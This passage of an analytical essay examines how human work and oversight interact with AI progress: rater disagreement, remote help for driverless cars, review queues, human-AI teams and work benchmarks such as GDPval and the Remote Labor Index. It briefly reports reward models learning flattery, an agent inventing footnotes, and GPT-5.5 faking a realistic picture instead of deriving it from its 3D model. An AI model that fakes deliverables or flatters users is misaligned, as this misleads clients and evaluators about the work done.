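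They conclude more generally that the share stays above zero as long as there is any drift. This is because the equation for the stock assumes that only people can replace what goes out of date. Tools that made each human-data worker ten times as productive would make the stock ten times as large, but they would not change the share, because worker productivity does not appear in the share's formula. If AI systems could update the stock without people, however, the share could fall to zero despite the drift.

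There may be a commercial interest too. The first author, Ali Ansari, has the same name as the chief executive of Micro1, and the paper refers to "our platform data".

A fuller version of the model has several kinds of task and allows a weak one to limit the rest. Suppose there are two kinds, with capabilities of 9 and 1. Their ordinary average is 5, but one formula for tasks that depend on each other gives

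1 / (0.5/9 + 0.5/1) = 1.8

Raising the weak capability from 1 to 2 lifts this figure to 3.3, while raising the strong one from 9 to 10 lifts it only to 1.82. The weak capability is a bottleneck skill, so buyers will pay most for data that improves it, and wages will be highest where few people are qualified to produce that data. Developers could therefore spend heavily on specialised data even if a general ability accounted for most of the differences between models.

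### Whether AI can replace human graders

Whether people stay necessary depends partly on whether AI can take over the grading, as it already has in some training. After learning from a limited number of human comparisons, a reward model can score far more answers than people could read. But Dzieza and Field report that models trained this way learn simple tricks, such as telling users they have made an excellent point, more readily than harder habits, such as checking facts against reliable sources.

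Direct comparisons of AI and human graders give different results for different kinds of judgement. GPT-4o's ratings for the ADeLe project agreed closely with people's, but models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. GPT-4o followed detailed guides, which may explain part of the difference.

Rubrics are an attempt to give every field such a guide. Deciding that an answer about an unresponsive neighbour should mention a defibrillator takes medical knowledge, but checking whether it does takes almost none. AI may therefore take over the checking well before it can write the standards. Mercor divides its recruitment similarly, with an AI system interviewing applicants and staff reviewing the interviews.

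### How far human graders disagree

An AI grader can't be expected to agree with people much better than people agree with each other. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, measured how well human raters agreed in data OpenAI had collected on summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and 17 versions of AI systems.

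The researchers calculated weighted kappa for the 371 summaries that had at least two raters. Weighted kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Quality | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 |
| Coverage of the article | 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 |
| Coherence | 0.31 |

Raters gave exactly the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but some of that agreement could be chance, because most of them gave many 7s. Two raters who each gave a 7 to a random 80% of summaries would both give a 7 to about 64% of them. Having so many scores near the top also lowers kappa, so kappa values such as the 0.50 may make the raters look less reliable than they were.

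If disagreement is random, averaging several raters reduces it. Treating the 0.47 for overall quality as a correlation between two raters, the average of n raters would correlate with the average of another n at

0.47n / (1 + 0.47(n − 1))

This gives 0.73 for three raters and 0.82 for five. Averaging doesn't help with systematic differences, such as a uniformly harsh panel. Some raters give everything low scores, while others keep to the middle of the scale, which hides real differences in quality.

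Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish correct for these habits with the many-facet Rasch model, a form of item response theory that adds the rater to the equation:

log(chance of a score of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

Suppose quality minus both the criterion's strictness and the threshold equals 1. When choosing between two neighbouring scores, a rater of average severity (0) would give the higher one 73% of the time. A harsh rater (severity 1) would give it 50% of the time, and a lenient rater (severity −1) 88% of the time. Each rater has their own thresholds, which reveal a preference for the middle of the scale.

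An AI system called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of those two had received scores from a rater who graded harshly and tended to stay near the middle of the scale.

That is a surprisingly large change, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, and a harsh rater should lower all their scores by similar amounts. The method may explain part of it. The researchers analysed each system separately because a version that included all of them could not be estimated, and separate analyses may not share the same zero point. They call the study a proof of concept.

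Correcting for harsh raters would achieve little in HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' judgements to differences between the physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The other 81.8% is specific to the case.

Missing information accounts for about 3% of the variation, a small part of that remainder. It multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, so a case with a 20% chance of disagreement would have a 39% chance if important details were missing. More complete case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly. Doctors disagreed no more on questions that medicine has not settled than on others. When a model loses points on a case that doctors disagree about, the cause may be one doctor's reading of it, and paying more doctors to grade would not by itself show that the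 model lacks a medical skill.

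## Where people step in, and whether they improve the result

People help train and test AI through human-data work, and they stay involved with many systems after release. They respond to help requests from driverless cars, review decisions that software flags as uncertain, or redirect coding agents that have gone wrong. The intervention rate is how often they do this per mile, case or task. It depends on how much human skill a system still lacks, but also on which cases the system handles and how cautious its designers have made it.

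### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, employs remote assistance agents who advise its cars over a data link. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 of its 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so an average ride takes less than two minutes of agent time, including waiting time. By September, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

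Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff only give advice, for example about an unusual road closure, and that the truck follows the advice only if it can do so safely. Waymo said its staff do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and that a specialist team in the United States also deals with collisions, the police and towing. At May Mobility, staff can approve moves outside a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

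Some of this help provides skill that the software lacks, such as making sense of a strange road layout. Some of it may just be giving permission, since a company can require a person to approve an unusual move even if its software would usually choose correctly. A request for approval therefore doesn't show that the person is the better judge.

Sometimes the person who steps in judges worse than the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car's software sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five human drivers also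 passed the bus. Recognising a school bus takes no rare skill, so the agent may have made a slip, but the board had not determined the cause when it published the account in March. An intervention rate would count this exchange the same as a helpful one.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo wrote in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gave no figures. It also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. Requests therefore far outnumber the times a car needs a person's answer.

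### Fewer requests, harder requests

A falling request rate can hide the fact that the remaining cases are harder, because software usually learns to handle the easy ones first. Suppose a fleet makes 90 easy requests and 10 hard ones per 100,000 miles, and agents answer 99% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones correctly. An update then lets the cars handle all the easy cases themselves.

| Per 100,000 miles | Before the update | After the update |
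|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers from agents | 2.9 | 2 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 2.9% | 20% |

The intervention rate falls by 90%, but the number of wrong answers falls by only about a third. The company needs fewer agents, but each needs more skill because no routine work is left.

Human help also has to arrive in time. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers left some cars adding to the congestion.

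An average rate is little help in predicting this. If 70 agents take 20 seconds per request, they can answer 210 a minute. At 100 requests a minute hardly any car waits long, but at 300 the backlog grows by 90 every minute. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. The cars then need someone to make a judgement about the whole street, and a count of their individual requests doesn't show that need.

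The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle regulator, used to require companies testing driverless cars to report every disengagement, meaning every time the car left autonomous mode, even as a precaution. It dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new requirements to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These figures depend less than disengagement counts do on how readily a company tells its staff to take over.

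### Review queues

Tesla's remote staff work through a queue of help requests. In content moderation and medical imaging, software can similarly decide the clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person. A moderator may know that a threatening sentence is a song lyric, or that an insult is a joke between friends. A radiologist may know from earlier scans that a suspicious shadow has not changed in five years. People in these roles contribute both skill at reading posts or images and information that the software never received.

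In a review queue, the operator chooses how confident the software must be to decide a case alone, and that choice sets the intervention rate. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which its software decides 900,000 and sends 100,000 to moderators. The platform then lowers the confidence it requires, so the software also decides 70,000 of the posts that moderators used to see. The software gets 15% of these wrong, while moderators got 8% wrong.

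| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to moderators | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Intervention rate | 10% | 3% |
| Mistakes on the 70,000 posts | 5,600 | 10,500 |

The intervention rate falls by 70%, but the software is no better and the platform makes 4,900 more mistakes a day. Waymo made a partly similar change after the San Francisco power cut. It updated its cars to drive more decisively during an outage, but it also gave them more information about the outage, which should improve their decisions.

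A review queue also leaves out mistakes in posts that the software classifies with high confidence. If the software wrongly decides 1% of the 900,000 clear posts, moderators never see those 9,000 mistakes a day, even the ones they would easily spot. The platform would have to send moderators a random sample of the clear posts to find out what they could add.

### AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' success rates on OpenAI researchers' own tasks generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

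An AI classifier produced these figures and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. "At least once" covers both giving a short clarification and redirecting the AI away from a hopeless approach. The figure also doesn't show how many of these tasks would have succeeded without help.

Changes in what researchers delegate can hide progress too. Suppose agents need help on 20% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, and four-fifths of the tasks are short. The overall rate is 28%. The agents then improve, needing help on 10% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and researchers respond by making half the tasks long. The overall rate rises to 30%, even though the agents have improved on both kinds of task. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks by length, but researchers may also choose harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust the agents.

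By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. Faster coding would then speed up research less and less.

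Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the judgement that OpenAI leaves to people. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learnt from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, separate funds for experiments and open access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

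The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators who had predicted the outcome expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but then dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and neither started again after its approach failed. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The author who reviewed it called this conclusion "a huge leap".

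An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents treated serious flaws much like minor ones and responded with caveats and narrower claims. The human experts added a sense of which flaws make a paper unacceptable. The AI reviewer may have lacked that sense too, since it rejected every draft and was never given a good paper to recognise.

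Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software. This agent used real data, whereas the first had mostly used artificial examples, but its experiments were also too small and it made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The study had no human comparison. The original authors had worked for months, and a skilled researcher with six days might not have written an acceptable paper either. Still, the deadline probably doesn't explain the contrast between the engineering and the choice of experiments, because the first two agents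 finished early with money left.

Both papers failed despite excellent engineering, which suggests that research judgement is a bottleneck skill. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the study doesn't show that AI models differ from one another on more than one dimension.

### When a second judge helps

If people and AI systems had separate skills, we would expect complementarity, meaning that they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the team's error with the person's and the AI system's errors on the same data. A team can meet this definition even if both members have exactly the same skill.

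Suppose a person and an AI system both estimate the weight of a parcel. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for the AI system and 1.5 for the person. The best combination gives each estimate a weight in inverse proportion to its variance, which is 0.6 for the AI system and 0.4 for the person:

combined variance = 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.6

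Adding the less accurate judge cuts the variance by 40% because the errors partly cancel. The example doesn't assume that the person has any skill the AI system lacks. A second AI system as accurate as the first, with independent errors, would have reduced the variance further, to 0.5.

The important assumption is that the errors are independent. If the person's errors correlate with the AI system's at 0.5, the best combination has a variance of 0.88. At a correlation of 0.82, the person adds nothing. Two copies of one AI model will probably share many errors, so a person can be a more useful second judge than another copy, despite being less accurate.

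A good experiment would therefore compare a human-AI pair with two people and with two AI systems. In a 2022 paper cited in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues worked out when the mixed pair should win. If it does, a person and an AI system make less similar errors than two people or two AI systems do. That is closer to evidence of separate skills, but the errors might still be scattered across cases without any pattern.

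The missing pattern is that each party does reliably better on a kind of case that someone can identify beforehand. The table compares two invented pairs in which each member gets 75% of answers right. Half the cases are kind A and half are kind B, and the two members' chance errors are independent.

| | Same skill | Different skills |
|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy on A and B | 75% and 75% | 90% and 60% |
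| AI system's accuracy on A and B | 75% and 75% | 60% and 90% |
| At least one of them is right | 94% | 96% |
| Accuracy if each case goes to the better party for its kind | 75% | 90% |

At least one member of each pair is nearly always right, so that figure can't distinguish the two pairs. Sending each kind of case to the party that handles it better raises accuracy to 90% if their skills differ, but has no effect if they don't. The advantage must also hold on new cases, because a search of old data can turn up kinds of case that favour one party by chance.

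### Routing cases to people or to AI

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tried this kind of sorting on real answers. On one dataset of 717 items, people working alone were right 46.1% of the time, Google's Gemini 48.8% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 53.4%. A perfect sorter, which picked the right answer whenever either the person or the model had it, would have scored 66.3% with Gemini and 70.4% with Sonnet. The study tested three sorting rules on four pairings of an AI model with a group of people, and no rule did better than the AI model alone in any pairing. The best only equalled it, which a rule can do by always choosing the model's answer.

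Luck alone could produce the gap between 48.8% and 66.3%, so it need not reflect a large reserve of human skill. If the unaided people's answers and Gemini's had been right or wrong independently, at least one would have been right 72% of the time. The observed 66.3% is lower, as expected if some items are hard for both. The failure of the three sorting rules is therefore consistent with a single shared skill, but also with separate skills that the rules lacked the information to detect.

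The comparison also favours the AI models, because each model's answer was the most common of five attempts, while the human score is the average accuracy of individual answers. Three people rated each item, and a majority vote among them might have raised the human score.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on human-AI teams. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their findings as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. The last column of the table converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen team result beats a randomly chosen result from the comparison group, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

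| Team compared with | g | Chance that the team does better |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 67% |
| Whichever party is better alone | −0.23 | 44% |
| The person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 63% |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | 35% |

AI usually helped the person, but adding a person to a stronger AI system usually made the result worse. These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments predate today's leading language models and most used simple classifiers. Results also varied greatly, and about 98% of that variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average effect of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team.

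Poor weighting could explain why weaker partners made results worse. In the parcel example, a plain average of the two estimates has a variance of (1 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.625, almost as good as the best combination. If the person's variance were 4, the plain average would have a variance of 1.25, worse than the AI system's 1. Giving the AI system's estimate a weight of 0.8 and the person's 0.2 would reduce the variance to 0.8, so the person could still help. People who give their own estimate half the weight will therefore do worse than the AI system alone once it is sufficiently more accurate than they are.

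A more recent experiment, in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), found a clear gain. Stock managers must decide how much to order before they know what customers will buy. In the first arrangement, a person decided with advice from a conventional planning algorithm. In the second, a language model decided with the same advice. In the third, the algorithm advised the language model, which then advised a person. The researchers kept customer demand and delivery times the same in all three arrangements and compared average scores across three stock-keeping problems.

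The human-AI team scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the other two arrangements (0.484), and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.0001). But the team also had one more decision-maker than either of the others. The person may have known something about ordering that the language model didn't, or may have caught occasional blunders that a second language model would also have caught. Testing a team in which one language model advises another would help to separate these explanations. The human benchmark is also an average over participants, so the result doesn't show that the team would beat the best participant working alone.

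*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* cites research in which language models did about as well as human forecasters, and research in which people and AI each held independent information about the true answer. Combining human and AI forecasts should then improve accuracy, as in the parcel example, even if people aren't better at any identifiable kind of forecast.

### Lacking a skill or deferring wrongly

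When adding a person makes the result worse, the person may lack the skill or may have it but fail to use it. A researcher can tell which by asking the person to answer both before and after seeing the AI system's answer.

| First answers | Questions | Person's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI system right | 24 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 |

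The person ends with 72 right, which is better than alone but worse than the AI system, the same pattern as in the 106 experiments. Someone with no useful skill would have almost no questions in the third row. This person had 14, and on ten of them dropped the right answer to follow the AI system. They also rejected good advice on 12 questions. To fix both problems, they need better signs of when the AI system is likely to be wrong. Teaching them more about the subject would do little for either.

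Experiments have found both kinds of mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), which found that people discount AI advice when it is right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people who received one form of help from Sonnet were right 50.2% of the time, compared with 46.1% for those without help, but they would have reached 53.4% by copying Sonnet's answers. People who received a different form of help from Gemini scored 44.7%, slightly below those without help. Gemini's advice may have led some of them away from correct answers, but with about 2,150 answers in each group, a difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance.

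Software can also make a mistake by following a person's bad advice. The driverless car companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report cites the Austin school bus incident as a reason to doubt this. The car had stopped correctly and drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer.

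## Whether a general score predicts success in paid work

Most jobs need several skills, and how well an average score predicts success at a job depends on how those skills combine. Suppose a client orders a market report from an AI system that gets the data and the text each right 95% of the time, but the charts only 40% of the time.

If the client pays separately for each part, the average of the three rates, 0.77, is the right summary. If one bad part makes the whole report useless, the chance of an acceptable report is the product of the rates, 0.36, when the parts fail independently. It is the lowest rate, 0.40, when every report with bad data or text also has bad charts.

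| Success rates | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Perfecting the two strong skills raises the average by the same amount as improving the charts by 10 points. But improving the charts raises the product more than twice as much, and only that change raises the minimum. A forecaster who sees only that the average rose to 0.80 can't tell which improvement happened.

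### Weak links and O-rings

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) builds a similar rule into a model of production. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and a firm can't make up for a worker's carelessness by hiring two such workers.

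In this model, a rising aggregate score can make the remaining human work more valuable, until AI can do that work too. Suppose a person who gets charts right 95% of the time takes over the charts in the market report. If the AI system's other two skills are at 0.95, the person raises the chance of success from 0.36 to 0.86, a gain of 0.50. If those two skills improve to 1.00, the person raises it from 0.40 to 0.95, a gain of 0.55.

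The product rule also implies that success on whole projects can rise slowly and then fast. In a project with ten independent steps, a 70% success rate per step gives a 3% chance of completing it. At 90% per step, the chance is 35%.

Weak-link models, such as the one in Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), deal with quantities more than mistakes. Output depends mostly on whatever is scarcest, but a firm can move people and money to the weak link. The formula used earlier for human-data work is a weak-link model. It turned capabilities of 9 and 1 into an output of 1.8, and even unlimited capability in the stronger task would raise that only to 2. If an aggregate score rises because AI gets better at what it already does well, a weak-link model predicts little extra output and a shift of workers towards the tasks that AI does badly.

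### Two tests made from real work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 test AI on work that people had done for pay. OpenAI built one of them, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US output and, within each sector, the five or so mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, such as lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks.

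Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, built the other benchmark, which *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced. They bought finished projects, including product designs, animations and architectural plans, from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork. They left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
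|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public and provide the main scores | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Judges | experts in the occupation, comparing unlabelled work | three trained evaluators, who know which work is the professional's |
| Time per judgement | over an hour | about 11 minutes |
| AI succeeds if | its work is at least as good as the professional's | its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it |
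| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (an agent called Manus) |

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals on GDPval by February 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Scores on the Remote Labor Index stayed low for longer. The best in July 2026 was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 10 November, the leaderboard had Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen.

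A success rate of 41.3% is 99 of 240 projects, and the margin of error from chance alone is about 6 percentage points either way. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by one success.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were run. At launch, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* capped spending at $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the cap was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose computation costs more. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until the work passed or the budget ran out.

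### Why one model gets two such different scores

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Length seems a likely explanation, since a 29-hour project takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of four independent parts would complete all four about 6% of the time.

But when the Center for AI Safety sorted the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, it found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The curves are rough because the models had completed few projects, but they show no sign of the steep fall that the product rule would predict if longer projects simply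 had more steps.

The kind of work probably matters more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes many projects in video, audio and 3D design. A model that writes well but can't tell whether a 3D design looks right could do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index.

GDPval's prompts also provide the full context of each task, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* contrasts these detailed instructions with the vaguer ones that freelancers get. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because Mazeika and colleagues took each brief and its files from the freelancer who had completed the project, to ensure the materials contained enough information.

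The human level is below 100% for both percentages. A second professional who did every GDPval task equally well would win or tie at least half of the comparisons, so parity is near 50%. Likewise, an equally good second freelancer would score somewhere between 50% and 100% on the Remote Labor Index, but nobody has reported that figure. Fable 5.2's 41.3% may therefore be closer to a typical freelancer's level than it looks.

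The evaluators' reported 94.4% agreement doesn't show how reliable their judgements are either. Nearly every project failed at launch, and two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

### What goes wrong

At launch, evaluators on the Remote Labor Index found these problems in the AI agents' work. One piece of work could have several.

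| Problem | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Parts that don't match | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did best at making sound effects and logos, writing reports and collecting data from the web. A year later, Welingelichte Kringen still lists audio, images, reports and data among agents' strengths. It lists projects with many files that must fit together among the hardest.

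Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially visual or audio work, so the ability to check work probably limits what agents can complete. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the room. An evaluator can catch this only by opening the 3D file.

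AI judges have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched the human pass rate on older models. On new models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3%. But its ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. A score can therefore rank models fairly well and still be badly wrong about how much of the work they can do.

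On GDPval, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. GPT-5 made some of its errors because it hadn't looked at the files it produced. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a general instruction to check layouts by turning files into images, other reminders, and a few more tools. The share of agents that inspected their work visually rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoilt more than half of GPT-5's PDF files disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring errors, down from 86%, so reminding the model to check didn't make up for all the skill it lacked.

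### How well general scores predict work

Newer models with higher scores on other benchmarks also tend to do better on both of these tests. It is harder to tell whether a test of one occupation measures anything that a general score misses.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a worker in each of 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and write requests for a chatbot. They kept 50 requests per occupation. A second language model then compared ten models' answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. The resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations.

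In most comparisons, these occupation tests predicted GDPval as well as or better than general benchmarks, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This is modest evidence that some skills are specific to an occupation. Part of the advantage may come from how the tests are scored, because GDPval and the occupation tests both use a judge to compare two pieces of work, while many general benchmarks count correct answers. The ten models were also mostly from 2025.

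Other results in the same study support a single ranking of the models. Wan and colleagues built 143 further tests from real chatbot conversations, one for each work activity, such as writing computer code. The models ranked similarly on most of them. One model had a clear lead on 37 tests, and on 35 of those it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is surprising for a smaller, freely available model. The AI judge may have given higher scores to its style, which would produce the same winner for almost any activity.

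These results fit Zhu's finding that the mean score on other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in scores on economic benchmarks, and that using several factors explained slightly more.

An overall score can rank models well and still hide large differences between occupations. In *ORQA* (2026), a set of questions on professional knowledge, the leading models correctly answered 78 to 80% of the questions for healthcare practitioners but only 36 to 43% of those for office and administrative support. The overall score would mislead an employer in the second group. *ORQA* also reports that the models' ranking changes between groups, but this is harder to establish. The healthcare group has 52 questions, so the gap between 78% and 80% is about one question.

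A general score also depends on what its makers chose to test. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* summarises a study by Zora Wang and colleagues, who matched over 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks to US government descriptions of work. They found 8,622 matches with computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million Americans, and 676 with management, which employs 11 million. GDPval covered more computer-based work activities than any other single benchmark, at 47.8%. An average of such benchmarks would mostly measure software work, and would predict success in management only if both kinds of work depend on the same ability.

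Narrow tests of "intelligence" may be worse predictors. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with people's preferences between chatbot answers. They found that the higher-scoring model was often not the one people preferred.

### One researcher's job

Anson Ho, first author on the paper behind Epoch AI's index, tried a more direct test in early 2026. He gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and judged whether he would use the result.

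| Task | Result | When Ho expects an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey results | readable, but with so many errors that Ho would rather start again | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | main text copied to one site, footnotes made up | mid-2028 |

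Copying the article takes Ho about two hours of dull work, while he guesses that building the website would take someone several days. Yet he expects AI to manage the website first, because coding is easier to check and more lucrative for developers to improve. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it read the article one screenshot at a time.

The writing task illustrates the product rule. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new errors appeared. The article was mostly correct but saved him no time.

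One person's three tasks can't represent an occupation. Ho also picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI and judged the results by his own taste. But the trial took place after GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval, so it illustrates how much a benchmark of self-contained tasks can leave out. Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar view of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but think even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job.

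Epoch AI has since widened the trial to more of its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. This score averages partial successes, so if the unmet criteria include the footnotes of one article and the central graph of another, a person still has to fix both.

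Ho doubts he would lose his job even if AI mastered all three tasks, because he would move on to the work that remained. For example, if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho thinks such bottlenecks can shift surprisingly far, and that people often discover them only when they reach them.

### Whether bottlenecks can fall together

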